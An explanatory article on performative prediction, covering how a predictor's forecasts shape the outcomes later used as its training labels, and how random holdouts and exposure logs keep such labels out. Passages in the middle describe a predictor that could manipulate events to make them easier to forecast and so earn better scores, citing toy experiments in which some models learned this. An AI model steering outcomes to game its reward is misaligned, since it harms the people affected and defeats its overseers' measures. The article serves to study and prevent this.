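# Keeping a predictor's own influence out of its training labels: provenance rules and random holdouts

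## How a predictor's outputs get into its own training labels

A predictor is a trained model that gives probabilities for events, such as a patient having a stroke or a borrower defaulting. Developers train it on past cases, each labeled with its recorded outcome, by adjusting the model until its probabilities fit the labels closely. The usual theory assumes that the model's predictions don't affect the outcomes. This is true for rain but often false for loans, because a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) used this case in *Performative Prediction* to introduce the term "performative" for a prediction that changes the outcome it is about, through people or systems that act on it.

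Economists and sociologists discussed self-fulfilling forecasts for much of the twentieth century. Machine learning adds retraining. Because populations and habits change, developers periodically refit a deployed model to recent outcomes, some of which the model's own predictions have helped to produce.

### Once round the loop

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical example. Developers train a survival model on records from 2015 to 2020. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe acute respiratory distress syndrome who has also had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance is at least 10%, so this patient goes without it and dies. The death enters the records as the patient's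 outcome. In 2025 the developers retrain the model on data full of transplant patients who never got ECMO, and the new model predicts a 0% chance of survival for the next such patient.

The stored label is the same for this death as for one that ECMO could not have prevented. Even if the developers' original estimate of 9% was right at the time, it can go out of date without anyone noticing. If ECMO gets better for transplant patients, the improvement won't appear in the records, because no transplant patient receives ECMO.

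A prediction can also prevent the outcome it forecasts. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff see a high probability, give fluids and hydrocortisone at once, and the pressure holds. The stored label is "no hypotension", so the forecast looks like a false alarm. The model appears less accurate when treatment works better, and retraining on such labels lowers the forecasts for the patients who needed attention. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call loops like the ECMO case self-fulfilling and those like the sepsis case self-negating.

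### The outcome with and without the prediction

Let x be all the input the predictor has about a case, f(x) the chance of the outcome if nobody sees the prediction, and g(x) the chance if someone reads it and may act on it. A prediction is performative when f and g differ. The notation comes from *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2025), which is about updating medical risk scores and uses a pre-eclampsia score as its main case.

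The function f gives a patient's risk under ordinary care, not the risk if nobody treated them, so it includes the effect of whatever doctors do on their own judgement without a score. The function g changes when the predictor is replaced. It can also depend on other patients' scores, since staff on a ward with forty high-scoring patients have less time for each one than staff on a ward with four.

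*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem in causal terms. Before anyone uses a score, x affects the outcome along one path, and a model fitted to those data estimates that relationship, f. Showing people the score adds a second path, in which x determines the score, the score prompts an intervention, and the intervention changes the outcome. A model fitted to the new data estimates g, which depends on the score in use at the time. If every patient gets a score, nobody can observe f any longer.

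A label is exposed if the predictor's output could have affected the outcome it records, and unaffected otherwise. Naive retraining, which Liley and colleagues call "naive updating", means retraining on all new labels without distinguishing between the two.

### A score that settles on the wrong number

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues mention a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Their setting is QRISK3, a score that, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues explain, predicts the risk of blood clots and may prompt a doctor to prescribe blood-pressure drugs. To make the example exact, suppose that doctors treat no such patient without a score, so that f is 50%, and that once they have a score s, the chance of treatment equals s. The outcome rate among patients with that score is then

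g = 0.5 × (1 − s) + 0.1 × s = 0.5 − 0.4s.

The original model, which the developers fitted before anyone used it, gives 50%. Half of the patients therefore get treatment, and the outcome occurs in 30% of them. Naive retraining turns that 30% into the new score. Now only 30% get treatment, and the outcome rate climbs back to 38%. The rounds after that give 34.8% and 36.1%, and the score settles at 0.5/1.4, or 35.7%, where the score and the outcome rate it produces agree. Untreated risk was 50% throughout. (Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues offer 30% as the settled value, with treatment merely proportional to the score. That figure requires a chance of treatment about 1.67 times the score.)

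At 35.7%, the score passes any check against recorded outcomes. But a doctor who reads it as the patient's risk without treatment underestimates that risk by 14 percentage points. With the settled score, about 36 in 100 patients have the outcome, compared with 30 if the clinic had kept the original score of 50%.

Much of the research on performative prediction treats stability as the goal. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining on the outcomes it brings about would return the same model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that their framework omits the case in which nobody deploys the model, so f does not appear in it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions of social events are always achievable, however the predictions influence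 the data, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. The settled score of 35.7% is a small example of an accurate but undesirable prediction.

Retraining may never settle. It does in the example, where each round multiplies the gap to 35.7% by −0.4, so the scores zigzag towards that value. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses this kind of response, in which the outcome is a fixed part plus a feedback coefficient times the prediction. Without further adjustments, the scores converge only if the coefficient, here −0.4, lies between −1 and 1. Liley and colleagues proved that a steep enough response to the score produces a lasting swing between two values. If doctors treated everyone with a score above 40% and nobody below it, the scores in the example would alternate between 50% and 10% forever. Liley and colleagues illustrate the problem with influenza,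 where a risk assessment prompts mass vaccination, the next assessment finds little risk, and someone concludes that vaccination is unnecessary.

When the coefficient on the score is positive, repeated retraining moves the score in one direction. Suppose a bank charges a group of borrowers interest based on their score, and the effect of those rates makes their default risk 20% plus half the score. Naive retraining then moves the score from 20% to 30%, 35% and 37.5%, approaching 40%.

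In the treatment example, a developer could calculate the feedback and remove it. Hardt shows that three successive scores are enough. Dividing the change from 30% to 38% by the change from 50% to 30% gives the coefficient, −0.4, and 30% + 0.4 × 50% then gives the untreated risk of 50%. But the calculation requires both the fixed part, f, and the response to the score to stay constant, and a change in f is the usual reason for retraining. Hardt notes that when f and the response vary over time, the ratio no longer isolates the feedback without further assumptions.

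### Bias and incentive

The only problem discussed so far is bias. Exposed labels describe g, so a model fitted to them estimates g rather than f. A spreadsheet of past averages of these labels would be just as biased as a sophisticated model.

The way developers score predictions creates a separate problem of incentives. The standard tool is a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster who believes an event has probability q gets the best expected score by reporting q. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. A common example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An honest forecast of 100% for a certain event scores 0, while an honest forecast of 50% for an even chance scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. In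 general, an honest forecast of q scores q(1 − q) on average.

The forecaster with the certain event was no more honest than the other and scored better only because its event was easier to predict. This is harmless as long as the forecast cannot change the event. When it can, the forecaster can improve its score by making the event more certain. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that all strictly proper rules give better expected scores when the underlying probabilities are more extreme, so switching from one such rule to another does not remove this incentive.

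In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on the forecast. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published, with expected Brier scores of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09 (lower is better). A predictor that chose among them by expected score would avoid 60% but could choose either 10%, which leaves the bank safe, or 90%, which probably ruins it. All three forecasts are honest, so accuracy alone gives little assurance that the bank will be safe.

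The incentive can also favour a false forecast. In the treatment example, a forecast of 38.9% gets the best expected Brier score, although displaying it leads to an outcome rate of only 34.4%. The overstatement gets a few more patients treated, which makes the outcome rarer and so easier to predict, and this slightly outweighs the error (0.2278 against 0.2296 for the accurate forecast of 35.7%). Perdomo and colleagues derived the same kind of gap between forecast and outcome rate for a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The gain is tiny in this case, but Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the chance that results from it. For questions with two outcomes, they designed scoring rules that make the gap as small as desired, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. They showed that this is impossible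 for questions with more than two outcomes.

Whether a trained predictor would ever respond to such an incentive is a further question. Ordinary gradient training on stored labels does not directly reward influence. By the time the procedure computes the error, the labels are fixed, and no term in the calculation gives credit for having moved them. Hudson lists ways in which influence could arise all the same:

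- the model searches among possible predictions for the one with the best expected score, either by design or because it learned to;
- selection works on whole models, as when developers keep whichever of several deployed models scored best;
- a model that developers trained only on historical data generalises in an unwanted way once its predictions can affect outcomes;
- developers build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updating.

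In Hudson's toy experiments some models did learn manipulative behaviour, so the worry has at least a little evidence behind it.

### Keeping exposed labels out

Both remedies restrict training to unaffected labels. A provenance rule admits or rejects a label according to its recorded history. For example, the developers might admit only outcomes that were already settled when the predictor gave its first output. Nobody has to go without a prediction under this rule, but where everyone reads the score, it can leave no recent labels to train on. A random holdout produces new unaffected labels. The developers choose some cases at random, hide the predictions for them from everyone until the outcomes are known, and then retrain on those cases. Liley and colleagues suggested this for medical scores. In AI safety, Stuart Armstrong proposed a related design called the counterfactual oracle, a question-answering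 AI that earns a reward only when its answer stayed hidden from people. *The Case for Scientist AI*, a proposal for a safe predictor from the AI safety organisation LawZero, states the broader requirement as consequence invariance, which means that no training signal may depend on the downstream effects of the predictor's outputs. Its example of what can go wrong otherwise is a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then deliberately loses the game.

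In ordinary machine learning, "holdout" often means a test set, which developers keep out of training so that they can measure errors on fresh cases. Doctors may still have read every prediction in it. In a random holdout, developers withhold the predictions for randomly chosen people and do use their labels in training. The type of holdout can change which prediction appears more accurate. Suppose developers compare the settled score of 35.7% with the untreated risk of 50%. On an ordinary test set from the period when doctors were reading the settled score, 35.7% has an expected Brier score of 0.230 and 50% has 0.250, so the wrong number gets the better (lower) score. On a random holdout, 35.7% has 0.270 and 50% still has 0.250.

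Developers also cannot build a random holdout afterwards from patients who received a score but went untreated, a practice Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues explicitly rule out. Doctors left those patients untreated partly because of the score and partly because of things they noticed at the bedside that are not in x, so the outcomes come from a selected group.

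## Choosing which outcome the labels should describe

Unaffected labels record what happens when nobody reads the forecast, so a predictor trained on them estimates f. Whether f is the right number depends on how the reader will use it.

### Deciding whom to treat

ASPRE, the pre-eclampsia score that Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues study, estimates a woman's risk of this blood-pressure complication from measurements taken early in pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors want to give it only to women whose risk of pre-eclampsia is high enough. To decide, they need to know a woman's risk before the score prompts anyone to prescribe aspirin. If the score already counted aspirin's benefit, a woman who needs it would get a low score, and her doctor would have a reason not to prescribe it.

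Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, make the general argument that a predictor meant to help someone prevent a bad outcome should target the outcome that would occur without the intervention. They add that this avoids the need for retraining, but they assume that the population and its response to treatment stay the same. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues retrain because both drift.

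A random holdout records what happens without the predictor, which is not quite the same as what happens without the intervention. In an example from Mishler and Dalmasso, low-income applicants have a 30% chance of becoming homeowners without a loan, and a loan multiplies the odds by ten, which makes the chance 81%. Lenders who have no predictor approve 30% of these applicants, so a holdout would show 45% becoming homeowners, averaged over those who got loans and those who didn't. If lenders who read the predictor's output approved 90%, the rate would be 76%. The same applicants therefore have a 30%, 45% or 76% chance, depending on which outcome the labels describe.

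The 45% is f, which suits a reader who will add something to ordinary practice, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues intend for their scores. It is less useful to a lender, who must choose between the actions that lead to 30% and 81%. Estimating those two numbers requires a forecast conditional on the action, which hiding predictions doesn't provide by itself. The difference can matter in medicine too. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that some women in the original ASPRE data may have taken aspirin because their doctors were already worried, though they assume the effect is minimal.

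### A forecast that everyone will follow

For a traffic forecast, f can be badly misleading. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes drivers leaving a concert when an accident has partly blocked the main road. The navigation system recommends a small country road because it looks faster, and so many drivers take it that it no longer is. Suppose the country road takes 15 minutes if nobody sees a forecast and 50 minutes if everybody does. A predictor trained on unaffected labels would give 15 minutes. That would be correct if the system were switched off, but when everybody sees the forecast, the drive takes 35 minutes longer than predicted.

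The drivers need a forecast that includes their own reaction to it. (Developers would also struggle to collect the 15-minute label, because a single driver without a forecast still sits in the jam that the others cause.)

### Which labels developers can collect

**The outcome with the prediction hidden.** A random holdout supplies labels for this target, which is also the target of Armstrong's counterfactual oracle. In an Alignment Forum post, Rubi and Johannes note that collecting these labels is slow and expensive and gives up some chances to learn. They also explain that records from before deployment are an imperfect substitute because no prediction affected those outcomes. A model that forecasts what will really happen therefore fits the records as well as one that forecasts what would happen if its prediction were hidden, and nobody can tell from the records which of the two the training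 has produced. In a random holdout, people would normally have read the predictions, so the two models give different answers and the second fits the labels better.

**The outcome in a world without the predictor.** Doctors who have used a medical score for years may have absorbed some of its lessons and may apply them even to a holdout patient whose score is hidden. Records from before the score was deployed, or from a similar hospital that never adopted it, come close to showing outcomes without its influence. Rubi and Johannes see a harder problem with a powerful question-answering AI. If it didn't exist, people would have a reason to build another one and ask that instead. To exclude this, the forecast has to be about a world in which nobody can build such a system, and that world may be too different from ours for the forecast to be much use. They know of no way to train a predictor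 to make such forecasts, since developers cannot create that world for a random share of questions.

Rubi and Johannes suggest training the model to forecast **what would happen if people read a simpler predictor's output instead**, as a way to stay closer to the real world. The simpler predictor gives a fixed set of probabilities. Developers could probably collect labels with a variant of the random holdout, in which staff see an old score for randomly chosen patients and the developers retrain on those patients' outcomes. Those patients would at least have some score. But the new predictor must not affect the choice of the simpler one, or it could influence its own labels through that choice.

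Ordinary use of the predictor produces plenty of labels for **the outcome after publication**, but each one records the response to the forecast that people saw. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that if one model made all the forecasts, the data lack coverage because cases with the same x always got the same forecast. Nobody can then work out what a different forecast would have done. To do that, developers need records in which similar cases received different forecasts.

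### Forecasts that survive being published

To publish an accurate forecast, a forecaster has to find a number that is still right once people have read it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a formal account of LawZero's proposal, write the condition as

q = Q(y | x, do(the deployed prediction is q)).

Q is the trained predictor's probability, y is the event, x is the information about the case and q is the published number. The do( ) means that someone sets the published number to q, rather than observing that it was q. A published forecast of a bank run is normally evidence that the bank was already in trouble. Under do( ), the published number can change the probabilities of later events but is not evidence about earlier ones. A number that satisfies the condition is called a fixed point.

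Suppose the chance of a petrol shortage is 30% if no forecast is published. Publishing a forecast below 50% reassures drivers, and the chance falls to 20%. Publishing a forecast of 50% or more makes them rush to fill their tanks, and the chance rises to 80%. The fixed points, meaning the forecasts that are still correct after being published, are 20% and 80%. The forecast for the withheld case, 30%, is not a fixed point, because publishing it lowers the chance to 20%. If the published forecasts came from a simple predictor that always gives 50%, a model trained on the results would learn to predict 80%.

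The condition doesn't favour 20% over 80%, and, as with the bank run, the expected Brier score doesn't settle the choice either (0.16 for both). Rubi and Johannes point out that if the predictor itself chooses between such forecasts, its developers have to make sure that it chooses well for humanity, and that avoiding this problem was a large part of the appeal of an AI that only answers questions. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the scaffold, the code around the predictor, which must use explicit criteria that people can audit. For the petrol forecast, a sensible criterion would select 20%.

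Other cases have no fixed point. Suppose the event is a jam on the country road. If the forecast is below 50%, drivers take the road and the chance of a jam is 90%. If the forecast is 50% or more, they stay away and the chance is 10%, so no published forecast matches the chance it produces. Bengio and colleagues say that the scaffold can then select a prediction that roughly minimises the mismatch. Here that prediction is 50%, which leads to a 10% chance of a jam, so even the best forecast is wrong by 40 percentage points.

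As Perdomo recounts, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people's reactions to them can make them wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that accurate public forecasts can exist. A simple version of the argument works if the chance of the event changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. That chance is at least 0% when the forecast is 0% and at most 100% when the forecast is 100%, so at some forecast in that range the two must be equal. This argument doesn't apply to the country road because the drivers' response jumps at 50%.

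Such jumps are common where people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from Wisconsin public schools, which step in to help students whose predicted probability of graduating falls below a cutoff. Students' actual chance of graduating changes abruptly at that cutoff.

### The case against a stable score, and the case for one

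Performative stability extends the idea of a fixed point from one forecast to a whole model. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reject it as a goal in medicine. They object that doctors who see a stable score, such as the 35.7% in the earlier treatment example, will intervene less than the untreated risk calls for, whatever the treatment's price or dangers. A cheap, harmless drug and an expensive, dangerous one would lead to the same score if doctors responded to it in the same way.

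The stable value also depends on how strongly doctors respond to the score, so it's hard to see why a doctor should want it. If doctors in that example responded half as strongly, the score would settle at 41.7%, even though the patients' untreated risk would be the same.

The best argument for stability is that developers can achieve it without withholding anything. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the main methods for reaching it only require retraining, and that developers can check for it using only data from the deployed model. The main rival goal in this literature is performative optimality, which means having the lowest error on the outcomes that the model brings about. To check for that, developers would need to know what outcomes every other possible model would have brought about. A model can also do better on this measure by making outcomes easier to predict, which the remedies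 are meant to prevent.

Farina and Perdomo add that stability keeps developers from endlessly replacing a model because it no longer fits the data it produced. A single stable model may not exist, and finding one can be computationally intractable even when it does. They show that developers can avoid both problems by choosing at random among several models. An algorithm's regret is its total error minus that of the single model that would have done best on the same data. If the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, as it does for gradient descent under standard conditions, then a uniform random choice among all the models the algorithm has produced becomes stable. The proof requires no assumption about how people respond to predictions.

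A stable mixture may be of little use to the people who read its forecasts. On the country road, a system could publish 49% on half the nights and 51% on the rest. Jams would occur on half the nights overall, and the mixture's Brier score would be 0.258, close to the 0.250 that a constant 50% would get on the same records, so the mixture is nearly stable by that measure. Yet the chance of a jam is 90% on the nights with the lower forecast and 10% on the nights with the higher one. Perdomo also proved that a forecast can pass demanding tests of calibration, meaning that its probabilities match the observed rates, while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

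Hardt offers a more practical defence. He models an outcome as a fixed part plus feedback. For a video, the fixed part might be its quality, and the feedback the extra viewing it gets when the platform displays it prominently. He proves that retraining with a suitable penalty on large predictions converges to scores proportional to the fixed part, even when the feedback is much larger. These scores rank the videos correctly even though their absolute values are wrong, which could reasonably be enough for a platform that only needs a ranking.

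A hospital probably couldn't rely on the stable score. Doctors who prescribe above a risk threshold need the absolute risk, and even the ranking is reliable only if the feedback is equally strong for everyone. Hardt's formula for the stable score divides the fixed part of the risk by one minus the feedback coefficient. Suppose one group of patients has a risk of 30% and no effective treatment, so its coefficient is zero, while another has a risk of 40% and a treatment that makes its coefficient −0.8. Their stable scores are 30% and 22%, so the higher-risk patients, whom treatment would help, rank below the others.

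### A test for choosing the target

Before collecting labels, developers can ask which decision the prediction will inform and whether the prediction should include that decision's effects. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe aspirin wants to know what will happen if no one acts on the score, so the developers need labels that the score hasn't affected. A driver choosing a road needs a forecast that accounts for other drivers acting on the same forecast.

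Two people in the same hospital can need labels that describe different outcomes. A manager planning beds for the maternity ward needs to know how many women will develop pre-eclampsia after doctors have read the scores and prescribed aspirin. Labels from ordinary use of the score suit her forecast, but they would bias the one a doctor uses to decide whether to prescribe aspirin.

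## Recording who saw each prediction and when

A case of pre-eclampsia looks the same in a hospital's records whether or not the woman's doctor read her score. Developers therefore need an exposure log, which records who or what received each prediction and when, to tell which labels suit the doctor's forecast and which suit the bed manager's. They have to start the log before the first release because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards.

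### What the log contains

| Field | What to store | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | One key shared by the prediction, its releases and the label | Without it, nobody can match a label to the releases that came before it |
| Model version | The exact version, the versions it came from, and any models trained on its outputs | People may have acted on an earlier version's forecast |
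| Time of prediction | When the model gave the number, with a copy of its inputs at that moment | Exposure to this forecast cannot start earlier |
| Releases | The time and channel of each one, including automatic ones | One early release is enough to expose the label |
| Recipients | The people, groups and software that could open it | Recipients can act on a forecast or pass it on |
| Actions taken | Treatments, prices and other decisions, including decisions to do nothing | They help explain how the prediction changed the outcome |
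| Random assignment | The withholding rate, the random number and the result | They separate cases hidden by chance from cases hidden for a reason |
| Time of settlement | When the outcome could no longer change | A release after this time cannot affect the outcome |
| Source of the label | Who or what recorded the outcome, and whether they had seen the prediction | A forecast can sway the person who judges what happened |

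The model version matters because a label can be exposed to a retired model. Bengio and colleagues allow outcomes that follow one predictor's deployment to be used in a later training run. If doctors acted on version 3's score, the label describes what happened after they did so, even if it is used to train version 4.

The best documented example of recording random assignment is the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that learns which action to take, such as which story to put first on the MSN homepage. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) explains that, at the moment of each decision, the system logs the inputs, the chosen action and the probability of choosing it. It derives each random draw from the case's key and an application identifier, so anyone with the log can repeat the draw. In a random holdout, an auditor could use the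 same method to work out which predictions the system should have hidden.

The log must also keep the original assignment when someone overrides it. MSN's editors sometimes lock a story in place, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that typical systems record only the editors' choice, alongside a probability that belongs to a different action. When they simulated this error in 10% of the training data, the trained system's estimated performance differed by a factor of three between training and testing. With correct data, the two estimates were within 5% of each other. Similarly, if a nurse opens a score that the random draw withheld, the log should record both the wi​thholding and the opening.

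The list of actions is usually the least complete field. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that interventions may go unrecorded. An empty action field therefore does not mean that the label was unaffected. Developers still need whatever action records they can get, to recognise cases like the sepsis forecasts, where successful treatment makes a model look less accurate. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* reproduced this effect in simulations with a published model.

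Developers should also keep this field out of the predictor's inputs, because the actions are not yet known when the forecast must be made. When Agarwal and colleagues simulated a similar mistake by using the chosen action as an input, training and test performance differed by a factor of 8.7.

### Sorting a label

To sort a label, the developers collect every prediction about the case from the predictor and its related versions, then apply three steps in order.

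1. If any output reached a person or system that could act on it or pass it on before settlement, the label is exposed. It is also exposed if whoever recorded the outcome had already seen the prediction.
2. If the log covers every channel without a gap until settlement and contains no such release, and the recorder had not seen the prediction, the label is unaffected.
3. In all other cases the label is unknown. This includes cases where the times are too vague to show whether the release or the settlement came first.

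A single log entry can show that someone saw a prediction, but the log must be complete to support a claim that no one did. Even if no one saw the prediction for a case, predictions for other cases or by other models can still affect it.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) provides a useful precedent for wording the second result. The paper tests whether language models can predict how training runs will turn out. It reports a search of 963 development files for the test items and marks each item "no exact match in the declared scope". An exposure log could similarly name the channels and dates the developers checked.

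When choosing training data, developers should treat labels with unknown exposure as exposed, but record and count them as a separate category. Late log entries will move some of them to another category. The Decision Service waits a fixed time before matching actions with results, because otherwise it would train too heavily on the results that arrive fastest. An exposure log needs a similar waiting period, which developers should choose in advance and apply to all cases.

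### One question from creation to resolution

Suppose a forecasting site asks on 1 June whether dockworkers at a port will strike before 1 July. Version 4 of the site's predictor gives 30%. The withholding rate is 10% and the random number is 0.07, so the site hides the forecast. The dockworkers walk out on 18 June, which settles the outcome. On 19 June a scheduled job publishes the forecast by mistake. On 2 July a staff member who hasn't seen the forecast reads the port authority's notice and records "yes".

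The late release did not affect this label, because the strike had already begun. A developer who compared the release date with the recording date, 2 July, would wrongly call the label exposed.

But if no strike had started by 19 June, the outcome would still have been open, and the same release would have exposed it to the forecast's influence. If the job published a whole batch of withheld strike forecasts that day, the only unaffected labels would come from strikes that had already started, and a predictor trained on those alone would learn to expect a strike every time. After such a mistake, the developers have to drop the whole batch, including the early strikes. To prevent it, the site should hide every forecast until the question's deadline, even if the outcome is settled sooner.

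The log also has a gap. The server that sends the site's email digest has lost its records for 9 to 11 June, so on 2 July the label is unknown. A backup recovered on 5 July shows that the 10 June digest contained the forecast and went to one subscriber, a researcher abroad, so the label changes to exposed.

The researcher has no connection with the port, but on 12 June he copied the 30% forecast into a newsletter that the port's managers read. The site's log has no entry for the newsletter, which is why the procedure counts any release to someone who could pass the forecast on.

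### Deliveries and readings

A delivery record shows that the recipient could have read the forecast, but not whether they did or who else did. Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, traced 799 medication alerts that a Massachusetts medical group sent to primary care doctors' inboxes in 2010 and 2011. Someone other than the intended doctor opened 21.5% of the alerts, and 23.8% stayed unopened for more than 48 hours. Doctors who opened an alert without then opening the patient's record typically had it on screen for about 15 seconds.

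A larger number of delivered alerts can even mean that fewer were read. *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems*, a systematic review, quotes a study in which nurses ignored most of the alerts, so the software repeatedly sent alerts about the same patients.

A log can also miss forecasts that people did receive. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes several channels besides pop-up alerts, including dashboards that clinicians check when they like and worklists of patients above a risk threshold. Staff who trust such a list may assume that a patient who isn't on it is at low risk. Similarly, if the alert threshold is 10% and a patient scores 8%, the alert log has no entry, but the lack of an alert may reassure her nurse. Developers therefore have to log every score that feeds an alert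 or a list, including scores that don't trigger anything.

When sorting labels, it is safer to count every delivered prediction as exposure, even if nobody seems to have opened it. This discards some usable labels, but doctors choose which alerts to open, so patients whose alerts went unopened are not a random holdout, and neither are patients who received a score but went untreated. Records of who read a prediction are still useful when developers judge a model's accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow the model's recommendations.

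### Why missing entries are seldom random

Entries often go missing for reasons related to the outcome, so discarding incomplete cases can bias the sample as well as shrink it. *Trustworthy Experimentation Under Telemetry Loss* (Gupchup, Schneider and colleagues, 2019) describes a Skype experiment with a new design for the screen that asks users to rate a call. Ratings appeared to rise by 8%, but a bug had stopped the app from submitting poor ratings in the group with the new design. After Microsoft fixed the bug and repeated the experiment, the difference disappeared.

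Their other causes of loss include weak network connections, apps that close before sending their data, full storage on cheap phones, and wrong identifiers that prevent records from matching. Most of these affect some users more than others. Hospital logs also have gaps. Amroze and colleagues warn that some sites keep log data for only a limited period. Because the system kept no snapshots of doctors' inboxes, the researchers had to rebuild the inboxes' past contents from a year of messages.

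Gaps in the log can greatly bias a random holdout. Suppose a hospital withholds the scores of 1,000 out of 10,000 patients, and 200 of the 1,000 have the outcome, a rate of 20%. The log has gaps when patients move to intensive care, which affects 80 of the 200 patients with the outcome and 80 of the 800 without it. The procedure correctly marks all 160 as unknown, but the outcome rate among the remaining 840 is only 14.3%. If nobody had seen the 160 scores, leaving those patients out would make the new model underestimate the risk by nearly six percentage points.

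Putting the unknown labels back may bring in exposed ones, so neither including nor excluding them is safe. The developers can at least fit the model both ways. If the results differ as much as they do here, the developers need better records before relying on either model.

Counting cases can reveal missing records. If predictions are withheld at random for 10% of 10,000 patients, about 1,000 should be withheld, with a standard deviation of 30, so 840 complete records are far too few to be explained by chance. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) describes this check and calls a significant difference between planned and observed shares a sample ratio mismatch. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes how faulty data cleaning can cause a mismatch by removing particular observations after collection.

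The check fails when the loss is the same in every group. In another Skype experiment, Gupchup and colleagues found that over 10% of the video records were missing, although the groups showed no imbalance. One remedy they describe is to number the records in sequence before sending them, so that a skipped number reveals a loss. Each channel in an exposure log could number its records the same way.

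### What existing systems record

Online experiments come closest to a full exposure log. PlanOut, a Facebook tool described in *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014), logs an entry whenever a page's code requests an experimental setting. This separates users the experiment may have affected from those it certainly did not reach. eBay similarly counts a user assigned to an experiment as triggered only after the user visits the application, according to *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022). Both systems can record an exposure when a page loads but nobody looks at it.

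Logged probabilities show how chance entered a decision. Developers need them to weight the labels later, but can't use them to tell who saw a forecast. The Decision Service records these probabilities for real traffic. *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulated benchmark for debt collection, flags its randomised decisions and gives each of 44 combinations of contact channel and discount a known, equal probability.

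Hospital alert systems keep a partial record of who saw each prediction. The system described in *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* logs the time of each alert, the patient, the clinician and the buttons clicked in response. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* used records that also include how the alert appeared on screen. Such records start when an alert fires, so they leave out patients whose scores stayed below the threshold. Publishing standards do little to fill this gap. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, doesn't require researchers to report how predictions and the treatments that follow may affect performance.

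Logs of AI forecasts may record where a prediction came from but not who saw it. *AIMM* (2025), a system for detecting stock manipulation driven by social media, stores the time of each prediction, the trading day, the stock, the score, the predicted label, the model version and the run. It later matches these entries with confirmed outcomes. The log can show that a prediction came before the outcome, but it has no field for recipients, so it can't show whether a trader saw the prediction and acted on it. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* checks for a different kind of exposure, the leakage of test items into the development files.

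General provenance standards have the same limitation. PROV, published by the World Wide Web Consortium in 2013, describes data through the things involved, the activities that used or produced them, and the people or organisations responsible. Developers could use it to record that a doctor's decision used a particular score, but the standard doesn't require this.

LawZero's scheme requires metadata on the source, venue and time of every statement someone made. For a newspaper report of the port strike, this metadata would identify the newspaper and the date but wouldn't show whether the port's managers had read a forecast. The scheme also marks queries "noprediction" when the system releases no forecast. The marker alone doesn't show that a case was withheld at random, because the system also uses it when the predicted harm from answering is too high. Developers who want to use such cases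 as a random holdout still need a record of the draw.

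## Excluding outcomes the predictor could have affected

Once developers have an exposure log, they can write a provenance rule for choosing which labels to train on. The strictest rule needs little more than dates, but it admits few labels, and most of them are old. Looser rules admit more labels but rely on more assumptions about what people did with the forecasts.

### Outcomes settled before deployment

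The date rule from the first section is the strictest. It admits only outcomes settled before the predictor's first output, so nobody has to investigate the people who read its outputs.

Retired versions may also have affected outcomes, so the cutoff has to be the release of the first version. Every later version therefore has to learn from the same labels, all from before that release.

Labels go out of date. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that if risks keep drifting, the harm from never updating a score grows at least in proportion to the number of patients, however large the original dataset was. Risks can also change suddenly, as in their example of a financial risk score fitted before an unexpected disaster. Under the date rule, the developers could never use what happened after the disaster to correct the score.

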